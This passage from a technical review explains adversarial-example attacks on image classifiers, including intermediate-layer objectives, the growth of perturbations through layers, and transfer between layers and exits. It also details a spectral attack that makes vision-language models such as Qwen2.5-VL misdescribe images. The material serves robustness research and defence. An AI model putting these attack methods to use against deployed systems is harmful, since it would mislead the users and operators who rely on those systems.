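This distance is zero at the clean image and has no usable gradient there, so the loop can start from the image plus a little random noise. Spectral attacks can start from the clean image itself, by computing the direction in which a very small change grows fastest.

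Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, get the push from the ordinary classification loss, which they keep and extend. They maximise

J(x′, y) + λ · Σ_l ‖T(f_l(x′)) − T(f_l(x))‖₂ + η · Σ_i |R_i(x′ − x)|.

The middle term sums the distances over many layers, so this attack is less selective about depth than the others here. Zhou and colleagues first rescale each layer's activations to the range 0–1 so that layers contribute equally. The function T then takes the square root of each activation's size and keeps its sign, which reduces the influence of large activations. For example, rises from 0.81 to 1 and from 0.04 to 0.09 both become rises of 0.1, although the first is almost four times as large.

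The last term favours smooth perturbations. R_i is the average of the perturbation over a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. If all nine values are +ε, the average is ε, but if +ε and −ε alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the average has size only ε/9. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, and Zhou and colleagues argue that learned filters reflect this and smooth out rapid alternation layer by layer. A smoother perturbation should therefore survive to the output.

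They added the distance term because of the vanishing gradient. In a very deep network, the gradient of the final loss can become extremely small by the time it reaches the pixels, while the gradient from an intermediate layer passes through fewer layers. They observed that gradients in VGG16, which is comparatively shallow, were several orders of magnitude larger than in more complex networks, and that their method gained little on VGG16. This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, because their steps use only the sign of the gradient. A tiny gradient therefore moves the pixels as far as a large one, unless the computer rounds it to zero. The intermediate layers may help because they supply a better direction.

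Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, object to plain distance because it treats all activations alike. A classifier uses any signal that improves its accuracy, including faint patterns that another network never learned. An attack that maximises distance will disturb those patterns as readily as the dog's head, so it may work only on the network the attacker used. Even on that network, the attack can use its allowed perturbation to change activations that later layers hardly use.

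### Flattening a layer

Dispersion reduction also needs no second image and no label, but it doesn't maximise a distance. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, compare a layer's activations with a photograph whose objects disappear as the contrast falls. They minimise

O = Std(f_l(x′)),

the standard deviation of all the activations in the layer. The lowest possible value is zero, when every activation is the same and the next layer has no pattern to respond to.

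Their argument uses a simplified network in which the class scores are weighted sums of the activations a. Suppose the correct class c has the weights w_c and the score y_c = w_c · a. A small step that reduces the standard deviation moves every activation towards the average, and changes the score in proportion to

−Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when large weights tend to coincide with large activations. This is usually true for a correctly classified image, so the score of the correct class drops.

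Suppose a layer's activations are (6, 2, 1), which average 3. If the correct class has the weights (1, 0, −0.5), it scores 5.5, and a rival class with the weights (−0.5, 0, 1) scores −2. Moving each activation halfway to the average gives (4.5, 2.5, 2), and the scores become 3.5 and −0.25. If every activation reaches the average, both classes score 1.5. The attack has then removed the evidence for the correct class without creating any for the rival, and the prediction changes only if something else breaks the tie.

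Lu and colleagues therefore explain why the correct class's score falls, but not why a wrong class's score overtakes it. They also assume that a high score implies a positive covariance. If all the weights for a class were equal and positive, the score could be high while the covariance was zero, and flattening would not change the score.

The same reasoning applies to any activation that signals a useful feature, whatever the network's final task. Lu and colleagues assume that networks for classification, object detection and reading text have similar low-level features, so they attack an ordinary public classifier and expect the perturbation to disrupt the other networks too. The attack can't flatten activations much in the first layers, because the pixel budget limits it, or in the last layers, where the standard deviation is already small.

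### Following a known direction

The Intermediate Level Attack starts from an adversarial example that already exists. An ordinary output-layer attack produces an image x*, which causes the change Δ* = f_l(x*) − f_l(x) at layer l. This is the guide. The attacker then looks for a new image x′, whose own change is Δ = f_l(x′) − f_l(x), and maximises the dot product

O = Δ · Δ*.

The dot product multiplies the two changes entry by entry and adds up the results. It equals the length of Δ* times the length of Δ measured along Δ*, so it grows when the new change gets longer in the guide's direction, and movement at right angles to the guide adds nothing. Huang and colleagues regard the guide as a hint because it is probably not the best direction for fooling other networks but works far better than random noise. They let the new change deviate somewhat from the guide to make the disturbance larger.

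Suppose the guide is (3, 4) in a layer with two units. The candidate (3, 4) matches the guide and scores 3 · 3 + 4 · 4 = 25. The candidate (5, 5) points in a slightly different direction but is longer, and scores 15 + 20 = 35. An attack that maximised distance would choose the longest candidate, (10, −6), but it scores only 30 − 24 = 6 because its second entry has the opposite sign to the guide's.

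Huang and colleagues also offer a flexible version that scores length and direction separately:

O = α · ‖Δ‖ / ‖Δ*‖ + (Δ · Δ*) / (‖Δ‖ · ‖Δ*‖).

Here α is a weight, not the step size. The second term is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 when they point the same way. The balance depends heavily on α, as the same three candidates show:

| Candidate change | Length | Dot product | Flexible score, α = 0.5 | Flexible score, α = 3 |
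|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5.0 | 25 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 35 | 1.70 | 5.23 |
| (10, −6) | 11.7 | 6 | 1.27 | 7.10 |

With α = 0.5 the candidate (5, 5) still wins, but with α = 3, a value from the 2018 workshop experiments, the badly aligned candidate wins. In a real network, such a long, misaligned change may not be possible within the pixel budget, so the example illustrates the formula and not a typical attack. It does fit Huang and colleagues' finding that the best α differed between networks and took considerable tuning, while the dot product worked without any.

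#### What the guide assumes

According to the 2018 version, different networks learn similar low-level features, but their high-level features diverge from some layer onwards. The attacker should therefore aim at the last layer whose features most networks still share.

Maximising the dot product assumes that the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat surface at right angles to the guide. Huang and colleagues argue that this is a poor approximation early in the network, because many nonlinear layers follow. Near the end, it is very accurate for the attacker's own network, whose last boundary is exactly flat, but they suspect that the boundary most networks share is not flat there. The attack would then fit the attacker's network too closely.

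A bad guide also limits the attack, because taking a longer step in a poor direction doesn't correct the direction. When Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary guide with one that fooled four networks at once, the attack improved, most of all at early layers. An attacker needs access to several networks to make such a guide.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found that running the first attack for too long also makes the guide less effective. They made adversarial examples on one CIFAR-100 network, enhanced them with the Intermediate Level Attack and tested them on a network with a very different design. Guides from about ten steps worked best, and guides from longer runs got steadily worse. Without the enhancement, more steps helped. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples from early steps are less closely fitted to the source network.

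They therefore use every step of the first attack. Let Δ_t be the change at layer l after step t, and J_t the classification loss at that point. They look for a vector w that predicts the loss from the change,

minimise Σ_t (w · Δ_t − J_t)² + λ‖w‖²,

and then maximise Δ · w. The term with λ keeps w small. As λ becomes very large, w points in the direction of Σ_t J_t · Δ_t, a sum of all the changes in which those with a higher loss count for more. If the changes after two steps are (1, 3) with a loss of 1 and (3, 4) with a loss of 2, the new guide points along (7, 11). In practice the changes differ greatly in length, from almost 0 to over 100 on CIFAR-100, so Li and colleagues first scale each to length 1. With a single step, their method reduces to the original attack.

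### Imitating a class

The Feature Distribution Attack aims at a class in general, so it doesn't depend on a single image as the Activation Attack does. Inkawhich and colleagues freeze the network and train a small auxiliary classifier on the activations of layer l for each class of interest. Each classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units and one output, which estimates the probability p(c | f_l(x)) that the activations come from an image of class c. It resembles a linear probe, but its boundaries can be curved because it has hidden layers.

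For the attack, they attach this classifier to the network in place of everything after layer l. The gradient runs back through the auxiliary classifier, then through layers l to 1 to the pixels. The basic version maximises

p(t | f_l(x′)),

where t is the class that the attacker wants. A second version also lowers the probability of the correct class y:

λ · p(t | f_l(x′)) − (1 − λ) · p(y | f_l(x′)), with λ = 0.8.

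A third adds the relative distance from the clean activations:

p(t | f_l(x′)) + η · ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₂ / ‖f_l(x)‖₂, with η = 10⁻⁶.

Both additions push the image away from its starting point as well as towards the target class. The method takes a lot of preparation, because each combination of network, layer and class needs its own classifier. Inkawhich and colleagues ran most of their tests with ten ImageNet classes, and trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at only one layer in each of two networks.

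The assumption is that a network first builds features that suit the data and the task, then processes them further in ways specific to its own design. The best layer to target is therefore at the transition between these two stages. Features in earlier layers do not yet capture the class, so a classifier trained on them gives the attacker little guidance. If the classifier is trained on later layers, it learns what is peculiar to that network.

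Despite its name, the "distribution" objective relies on an auxiliary classifier that estimates how probable a class is given the activations, not how common those activations are among real images of the class. Activations unlike those of any real image can therefore score close to 1 if they lie far on the target class's side of the decision boundary. The auxiliary classifier is also a neural network, so an attacker may find activations that fool it but not the later layers of the original network, which play no part in the optimisation.

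### Weighting features by importance

The remaining family tries to disturb only the activations that the decision depends on. An early version treats strong activations as important. Wang and colleagues give the formula for an attack by Ganeshan and colleagues, called the Feature Disruptive Attack and also abbreviated FDA, which divides a layer's activations at their average over the channels (the outputs of the layer's different filters at one position). It maximises

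log ‖activations below the average‖₂ − log ‖activations above the average‖₂,

and so strengthens weak activations and weakens strong ones. A strong activation can be irrelevant to the class, however. The grass detector that Zeiler and Fergus found would respond strongly to a dog on a lawn.

Wang and colleagues measure importance with a gradient instead. Let s_y be the network's score for the correct class. The gradient of s_y with respect to f_l(x) shows how much the score would rise if each activation increased slightly. In their Feature Importance-aware Attack, this gradient supplies a weight for every activation, and the attacker minimises

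O = Σ_i w_i · f_l(x′)_i.

Minimizing the objective lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. For example, the activations (5, 2, 9) with the weights (0.8, −0.6, 0) give an objective of 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. Lowering the first activation to 3 and raising the second to 4 reduces the objective to 0. Setting the third activation, the largest, to 0 does not change the objective, although a distance objective would count it as a change of 9.

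A gradient from a single image is noisy and contains large values in regions away from the object. To reduce the noise, Wang and colleagues make N copies of the clean image, delete random pixels in each, and add up the gradients:

w = (1/C) · Σ_n ∂s_y(x ⊙ M_n) / ∂f_l(x ⊙ M_n).

M_n is a random mask of zeros and ones, ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel, and C scales the result to length 1. The masks change fine details but leave the general shape and texture. Gradients related to the object should therefore be similar across the masked copies and add up, while those tied to details of one network's solution should cancel. The masks cannot remove a pattern specific to the source network if it appears on every copy. The attacker also computes the weights only once, before the loop begins, so they describe the clean image and may be out of date once the activations have moved far from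 their original values.

A gradient can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose a class score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, although the feature has added 1 to the score. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 3 gives 1/3, and multiplying by the change in activation, 3, recovers the contribution of 1. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) estimates importance this way. The attribution of unit i is

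A_i = Δf_i · IA_i,

where Δf_i is the unit's activation relative to its value for a baseline image and IA_i, the integrated attention, is the gradient averaged over a path between the two images. The attacker then minimises a weighted total,

Σ_{A_i > 0} p(A_i) − γ · Σ_{A_i < 0} q(−A_i).

The functions p and q determine how much a large attribution counts compared with several small ones. The number γ sets the balance between removing evidence for the correct class and strengthening evidence against it. A plain sum would weight the two equally, but they may not be equally useful on another network.

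All these weights are estimates, and their errors carry over to the attack. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that success on other networks depends heavily on how the attacker estimates importance. It replaces the usual path for estimating importance with a nonlinear one, generated by an adversarial procedure.

Importance weights can also guide a targeted attack that, like the Intermediate Level Attack, starts from an existing adversarial example. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) computes one set of weights for the attacker's chosen class from randomly masked copies of the adversarial image, and another for the original class from the clean image. It blurs the weights slightly across neighbouring positions because the regions that convolutional networks rely on tend to form clusters. The attack then uses both sets to push the features towards the chosen class and away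 from the original.

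## How does a tiny change to the input grow inside the network?

Small pixel changes add up when their signs match a unit's weights and mostly cancel when their signs are random, as in the AlexNet filter with 363 inputs. The advantage of matching signs grows with the number of inputs. For a unit that takes in all 150,528 values of a colour photograph, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01 and a budget of 8/255, an aligned change moves the output by

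150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47.

Random signs typically move it by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12.

The aligned change is 388 times as effective, which is the square root of the number of inputs. If the weights' signs follow no pattern and the pixel values are all around 0.5, the unit's output for the original photograph is typically about 2 or −2. An aligned change of 0.0013 per value, a third of one brightness step in an image file, is then enough to reverse the output's sign.

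Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples is that many small input changes can add up to a large one. If each input changes by at most ε, a unit with n inputs and weights of average size m can move by up to ε·m·n. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately, so the total can grow with the number of pixels. The researchers tested the idea on a logistic regression classifier, which has no hidden layers, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, so a classifier can have this weakness without any feature hierarchy.

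The formula assumes that m stays fixed as n grows. But networks often start training with weights scaled in proportion to 1/√n, so that units with different numbers of inputs have outputs of similar scale. The largest possible movement then grows with √n instead of n. The effect of a random change shrinks by the same factor, so the effect of an aligned change is still larger by a factor of √n.

### From one unit to many layers

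Write δ_0 for the change to the image and δ_l for the resulting change in the activations of layer l. If the change is small enough, each layer treats it almost as a matrix would:

δ_l ≈ J_l · J_{l−1} · … · J_1 · δ_0.

J_l is the Jacobian of layer l, a table of how fast each of the layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. Multiplying the Jacobians up to layer l gives D_l, the matrix that a layer-targeted attack uses to carry gradients back to the pixels.

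How much a Jacobian enlarges a change depends on the change's direction. Every matrix has a set of input directions at right angles to each other, its right singular vectors, and it stretches or shrinks each of them by its own factor, the singular value σ_k. A change with the component α_k along direction k comes out with the length

‖J δ‖ = √(Σ_k α_k² σ_k²).

Suppose a layer has 1,000 input directions, one with a singular value of 10 and the others with a singular value of 1. A change along the first direction grows tenfold. A random change has about a thousandth of its squared length along that direction, so it grows by a factor of about √((100 + 999)/1000) ≈ 1.05. A layer can therefore barely amplify random noise but greatly amplify a change that an attacker makes along a particular direction.

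The simplest way to limit the growth across a whole network is to multiply the worst cases. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, state this with Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant, Lip(g_l), is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge the distance between any two inputs, and

Lip(f) ≤ Lip(g_1) · Lip(g_2) · … · Lip(g_L).

A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most it can multiply the size of a change to its input. For a weight matrix, the constant is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. Ten layers that each have a constant of 2 could multiply the size of a change by at most 1,024.

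This bound is usually far too high. Suppose one layer triples the first of two activations and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and triples the second. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the bound is 9, yet every change grows by a factor of exactly 1.5. The true factor would reach 9 only if both layers tripled the same activation. Growth in a deep network depends on whether the direction one layer amplifies lines up with the direction the next layer amplifies, which the norms don't measure.

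Goodfellow and colleagues made a related objection, that penalties on the size of weights overestimate the damage an attacker can do. Such a penalty treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it independently, but a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class at once. They expected the overestimate to be worse in networks with several hidden layers.

A layer with a norm above 1 may amplify a perturbation, but only in some directions. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, where they apply the bound to a small network that looks for malicious internet traffic and state that such a layer amplifies the perturbation. A layer with a norm below 1 shrinks every change, and Lin and colleagues use this fact in a defence that holds each layer's constant near or below 1.

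### Growth measured in trained networks

Because the bound is so loose, researchers have to measure the growth. Activations differ in scale from layer to layer, so most of them use a relative change,

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured how much adversarial perturbations changed the activations at successive layers of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They averaged the change over 30 adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and compared it with the change caused by Gaussian noise. The adversarial change grew with depth, and at the top of the network it was much larger than the change from noise.

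The researchers made this measurement after a defense failed. They had trained a network to remove adversarial noise from images, and on white-box attacks at this budget it cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164. Yet accuracy did not improve; it was 13.8% with the cleaning and 14.4% without it. They found that the remaining noise grew from layer to layer until, at the top, the change it caused was close to that caused by the full adversarial noise. Pixel error is therefore a poor measure of how much an attack disturbs the higher layers.

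Lin and colleagues found the same growth in VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They were studying quantization, which rounds activations to a few levels to save memory and computation. Rounding can erase a small disturbance, but it can also enlarge one. Rounding to whole numbers removes a change from 0.3 to 0.4, but turns a change from 0.4 to 0.6 into a change from 0 to 1, five times as large. In the first layer of another network, rounding to eight levels reduced the disturbance when the input change was limited to about 3/255 or less, and enlarged it at higher limits. In the deeper layers of VGG-16, where the disturbance had already grown, rounding enlarged it further, and the growth was steeper with fewer levels.

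Reducing precision to 32 levels noticeably lowered accuracy only under attack. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network classified 94.8% of clean images correctly at full precision and 94.7% with 32 levels. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 39.3% at full precision and 30.2% with 32 levels.

*Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports that in an ordinarily trained network, neuron sensitivity rises layer by layer under attack but peaks at the third layer under Gaussian noise. The paper suggests that the early feature detectors are sensitive to the fine random detail in Gaussian noise. It attributes the layer-by-layer rise under attack to the ReLU steps and finds that the convolutions counteract it.

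A ReLU can enlarge the relative difference between two inputs, although its Lipschitz constant of 1 means it can never enlarge the absolute difference. If the numbers entering a ReLU are (1, −10) for the clean image and (2, −10) for the altered one, the change is about a tenth of the length of the clean pair. The ReLU turns the pairs into (1, 0) and (2, 0). This removes most of the clean signal but leaves the change intact, so the change is now as large as the clean activations.

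#### A late jump in residual networks

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (Rothauge, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of where the growth comes from. It reports the singular values of individual layers' Jacobians in two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 56 and 110 layers. A residual layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what the layer adds to its input. The final ReLU sets some rows of this sum to zero. In most of these layers, many singular values were almost exactly 1, some were larger and others were zero. The values hardly differed between images.

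They then compared adversarial changes from the one-step attack with uniform random noise of the same size, using ten images. The 110-layer network has three stages of 18 residual units each. Both changes mostly grew in the first two stages, and the adversarial change grew faster. In the last stage, the random change shrank, while the adversarial change rose sharply near the end.

The jump is odd because the units at that depth have fewer singular values above 1 than earlier ones, so a change can grow in fewer directions. Rothauge and colleagues explained the jump by splitting the change into its components α_k. At the final unit, the adversarial change lay much closer to the direction with the largest singular value than elsewhere in the network. The random change showed no such alignment. This resembles the gap between aligned and random signs in a single unit, except that it arises between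 layers.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports similar results for a wider range of models. It compares clean images with attacked and harmlessly transformed ones across 12 combinations of dataset and model. Attacks exceeded the amplification seen under harmless changes much more often, and a single transition between layers often accounted for most of the total amplification. In many networks, therefore, the disturbance does not grow evenly with depth.

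Some of the growth in the late layers also comes from the choice of attack. An output-layer attack selects the perturbation that changes the class scores most, so a successful one must strongly disturb the last layers, whatever happened earlier. These curves describe only output-layer attacks. The disturbance from an attack aimed at a middle layer could peak there and then fade, so how a disturbance in one layer affects the others has to be tested separately.

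### Vulnerable without any learned features

If a tiny change needs only many inputs and nearly linear behaviour to grow, an untrained network should be vulnerable too. Several theorems confirm this for networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this vulnerability for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before, and conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed most of that restriction for networks of fixed depth.

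Their networks have fully connected layers, Gaussian random weights and a single output f(x), whose sign stands for the class. The argument begins with a linear function f(x) = w · x, where w points in a random direction. In d dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so f(x) is typically only about 1/√d of the value it would have if x and w were aligned. The shortest change that brings the output to zero has the length

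|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is about ‖x‖/√d. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of the image's own length.

The same reasoning works for a ReLU network if its gradient stays almost constant around x, out to the length of this short change. The network is exactly linear within a region where no ReLU switches between zero and a positive output, so the gradient changes only when units switch. Bartlett and colleagues split the total change in the gradient into one term for each layer and show that every term stays small. Their proof relies heavily on the narrowest layer up to a given point, because everything that passes through that layer has at most as many dimensions as the layer has units.

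They conclude that for any fixed input other than zero, and with probability at least 1 − p over the random weights, a small step along the gradient reverses the sign of the output. The relative size of the step is at most

c · √(log(1/p) / d),

provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. The constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a shallow network with a large input, the guaranteed step is tiny, but for a deep network of ordinary size the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Depth can even remove the problem. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so no small change can alter its sign.

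Research on this question continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the corresponding claim for convolutional networks.

These theorems leave out training, which is a serious gap. A random network's output is small compared with the change its gradient could produce, and its classifications are meaningless even on clean images. Training pushes the scores of the right and wrong classes apart, which should make the output's sign harder to reverse, but it also changes the weights and could create new sensitive directions. Bartlett and colleagues list as an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear and so are vulnerable for the same reason. The theorems show that small adversarial perturbations can exist in a network that has not learned to detect edges or dog heads, but they don't explain why a trained network would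 mistake a panda for a gibbon.

### Directions that amplify and directions that suppress

An attacker can use singular vectors directly. Khrulkov and Oseledets did so in 2018 with the directions that a layer's Jacobian amplifies most. The idea is to choose the perturbation that solves

maximise ‖D_l δ‖ subject to ‖δ‖ = 1.

If both lengths are Euclidean, the most amplified direction is the first right singular vector of D_l. The attacker can find it without writing out this enormous matrix, by starting with a random δ, multiplying it by D_l and then by the transpose of D_l, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each round strengthens the most amplified direction relative to the rest. The calculation requires no label or target image. Khrulkov and Oseledets connected it with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many different images.

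A universal pattern requires the most amplified direction to be similar from image to image. Rothauge and colleagues found stable singular values, which are consistent with this but don't establish it, because two images can be stretched by the same factors along different directions.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack at the opposite end of the spectrum, which steers activations towards directions that the next weight matrix almost wipes out. Suppose that matrix multiplies three activations by 2, 1 and 0.001. It turns (3, 4, 0) into (6, 4, 0), but turns (0, 0, 5), which has the same length, into (0, 0, 0.005). If an attacker can move the activations from the first pattern to the second, the matrix passes on almost nothing about the image.

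Their measure of success is the share of each vector's squared length that lies in the suppressed directions, averaged over the N vectors entering the matrix:

Ψ = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_j (v_j · z_i / ‖z_i‖)².

Here z_i are the vectors and v_j are the right singular vectors with the smallest singular values. For (3, 4, 0) the share is 0, for (0, 0, 5) it is 1, and for (3, 0, 4) it is 16/25 = 0.64. The full attack maximises

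−λ · C + (1 − λ) · Σ_m Ψ_m,

where C adds up the cosine similarities between clean and altered activations over all blocks of the model, and m runs over a chosen set of matrices. The first term is an existing attack that pushes activations away from their clean values, and λ sets the balance between the two.

#### Results on three models

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, which answer questions about images. For each model and budget, they altered 100 ImageNet photographs, asked "What is shown in the image?" and compared the answer with the one for the clean photograph. They compared the attack with six other methods, including dispersion reduction and a plain output-layer attack. Every attack had 1,000 gradient steps and a budget between 0.002 and 0.005. One of the two scores was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts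 share in the same order. Identical texts score 1, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Model | Matrices with a singular value below 0.001 | Best rival / spectral attack, budget 0.002 | Best rival / spectral attack, budget 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 24.9% | 0.282 / 0.196 | 0.199 / 0.010 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 27.7% | 0.439 / 0.422 | 0.291 / 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12.2% | 0.289 / 0.407 | 0.228 / 0.221 |

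On Qwen2.5-VL the advantage is large at every budget, and at the larger budgets the answers shared almost no wording with the originals. The paper reports a maximum reduction of 97.93% relative to the best rival, at a budget of 0.004, but its scores of 0.232 and 0.028 give 87.9%. The largest reduction calculated from the scores is about 95.6%, at a budget of 0.0045.

The claim that the spectral attack is consistently better does not hold for the other two models. On LLaVA-1.5 it usually did best, but other attacks were slightly better on both scores at a budget of 0.0025. On Gemma 3 the output-layer attack was clearly stronger at a budget of 0.002, and at larger budgets most differences between attacks were far smaller than the spread between images.

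The mechanism is better supported than the comparison between models. For Qwen2.5-VL, tuning set λ to 0, so the strongest attack in the study used only the suppressed directions. Steering activations towards the most amplified directions instead did little damage. The existing attack, which has no spectral term, also moved activations towards the suppressed directions before some of the fully connected layers, but not in the attention layers.

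Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also attribute the models' ranking to how common suppressed directions are, and say that Qwen2.5-VL has the most. Their table counts matrices with at least one very small singular value, not the suppressed directions themselves. LLaVA-1.5 has a larger share of these matrices than Qwen2.5-VL, although the attack gained much less on it. With only three models, the table can support at most a loose association.

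The attack also has practical limits. It is untargeted and needs the model's weights, and the researchers chose the matrices by trying each layer on a small validation set. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.002 is about half a brightness step, so saving the image as an eight-bit file would round each change to zero or a whole step. Residual connections may also carry information around a matrix that suppresses it.

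The amplifying and suppressing accounts describe different quantities, so they need not conflict. Khrulkov and Oseledets consider how much the change δ grows on its way from the pixels, whereas Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues consider how much of the whole activation vector survives the next step. A small perturbation probably has to grow before it can turn the whole vector towards a suppressed direction. The weak result from steering activations towards amplified directions therefore doesn't count against the amplifying account, because moving the whole vector towards those directions is not the same as finding a pixel change that grows.

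### Perturbing activations directly

In an activation attack on layer l, only the later layers act on the added perturbation η:

change in the output ≈ J_L · … · J_{l+1} · η.

Comparing the effects of perturbations at different depths should show how strongly each layer affects the output. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) reports that accuracy on clean images fell as perturbations reached more layers. It concludes that shallow layers influence the result more than deep ones, though a layer's contribution did not change linearly with depth. The paper therefore recommends adding noise only to shallow layers during training.

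A perturbation that enters early passes through more layers that can amplify it, but also more that can suppress it, as the random noise in the last stage of the 110-layer network illustrates. Adding perturbations to more layers also increases the total disturbance, so a falling curve alone doesn't show which layer matters most. Comparing layers requires making the perturbations similar in size, which is hard because activations have no natural scale.

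Goodfellow and colleagues tried to get around the problem of scale by rotating a layer's activations instead of adding to them. The perturbation is then limited by an angle, so making the activations larger doesn't weaken it. They trained networks successfully this way, but the benefit was weaker than with additive perturbations of the input. They also described the wider evidence on whether to perturb inputs or hidden layers as inconsistent. In one type of network whose activations level off, the two worked about equally well.

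Someone who can change only the pixels may be unable to produce even a well-scaled η, because D_l can shrink changes in that direction almost to nothing. A layer may therefore strongly affect the output and still be hard to disturb through the pixels.

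## When one layer is fooled, are the others fooled too?

Measuring how a perturbation grows shows how far the activations move, but not which class they come to resemble. To identify the class, researchers attack each layer in turn and, after each attack, read the predicted class at every layer. The results form a matrix with one row for each attacked layer and one column for each layer read. Every entry would show damage if layers always failed together, but only the diagonal entries would if they failed independently.

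### The matrix for one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, measured such a matrix for ResNet152, a very deep residual network. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained version on CIFAR-10, froze its weights and trained a linear probe at each layer. Every attack changed only the pixels, with a budget of 8/255.

They started with 128 attacks on the final classifier, each aimed at a chosen wrong class. At most depths, the probes were nearly as accurate on the attacked images as on clean ones. Their accuracy collapsed and the probability of the target class rose only in the last few layers. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the probes at most layers still classify it as a dog. *FACM* (2022) had already claimed that intermediate layers keep effective features under attack.

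Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked the probes themselves, using 512 attacks on layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53. Accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero, but each attack mainly harmed layers at a similar depth, so the full matrix of results splits roughly into early, middle and late groups.

An attacker who aims at one layer has no reason to disturb the others, so the matrix does not show that fooling them all is hard. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also averaged the class scores from different layers, and an attack on this average removed its accuracy with perturbations of around 3/255, about the same size as for the final classifier alone. A few layers with very high scores for the wrong class can dominate an average, so this doesn't prove that every layer was fooled. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence combines the layers in a way meant to prevent this. In *Evaluating the Robustness of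 the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) computed perturbations against the plain average and, with a few standard refinements, cut the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. A single small perturbation can therefore mislead enough layers at once to change their combined answer.

### Networks with several exits

Multi-exit networks provide a separate test. They have classifiers, called exits, at several depths, so they can classify easy images early and save computation. Unlike probes on a frozen network, the exits are trained together with the layers below them. *NEO-KD* (2023) reports how often an attack on each exit fools every exit in an adversarially trained network with seven exits on CIFAR-100. It uses only images that all seven exits classify correctly, and attacks one exit at a time with 50 steps of projected gradient descent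 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for three of these attacks.

| Attacked exit | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 15.0% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 27.5% | 32.4% | 73.3% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
| 7 | 16.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% | 17.6% | 21.0% | 35.6% | 80.0% |

Over the full matrix, attacks succeeded in 73% to 82% of cases at the attacked exit and in 23.7% on average elsewhere, and success mostly fell with distance. *NEO-KD* treats this as serious transfer between exits, which is reasonable when designing a secure system. In these results, most images that fooled one exit did not fool a distant one. The decline was gradual, with no sign of three separate blocks.

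Attacks on the middle exit fooled other exits most often, even when comparing exits the same distance apart. The attack on exit 4 fooled exit 1 in 27.3% of cases and exit 7 in 23.4%, and both are three exits away. In the other direction, the attack on exit 1 fooled exit 4 in 17.8% of cases, and the attack on exit 7 fooled it in 17.6%.

How often an attack on one exit also fools the others depends on training, not on depth alone. When the network also learned to make its earlier exits copy the last one, the average success rate on exits other than the one attacked rose to 33.4%, and an attack on exit 6 fooled exit 7 in 63.3% of cases. The average fell to 20.1% when training combined a method that gives the exits different wrong classes to learn from with another that teaches each exit from its neighbours.

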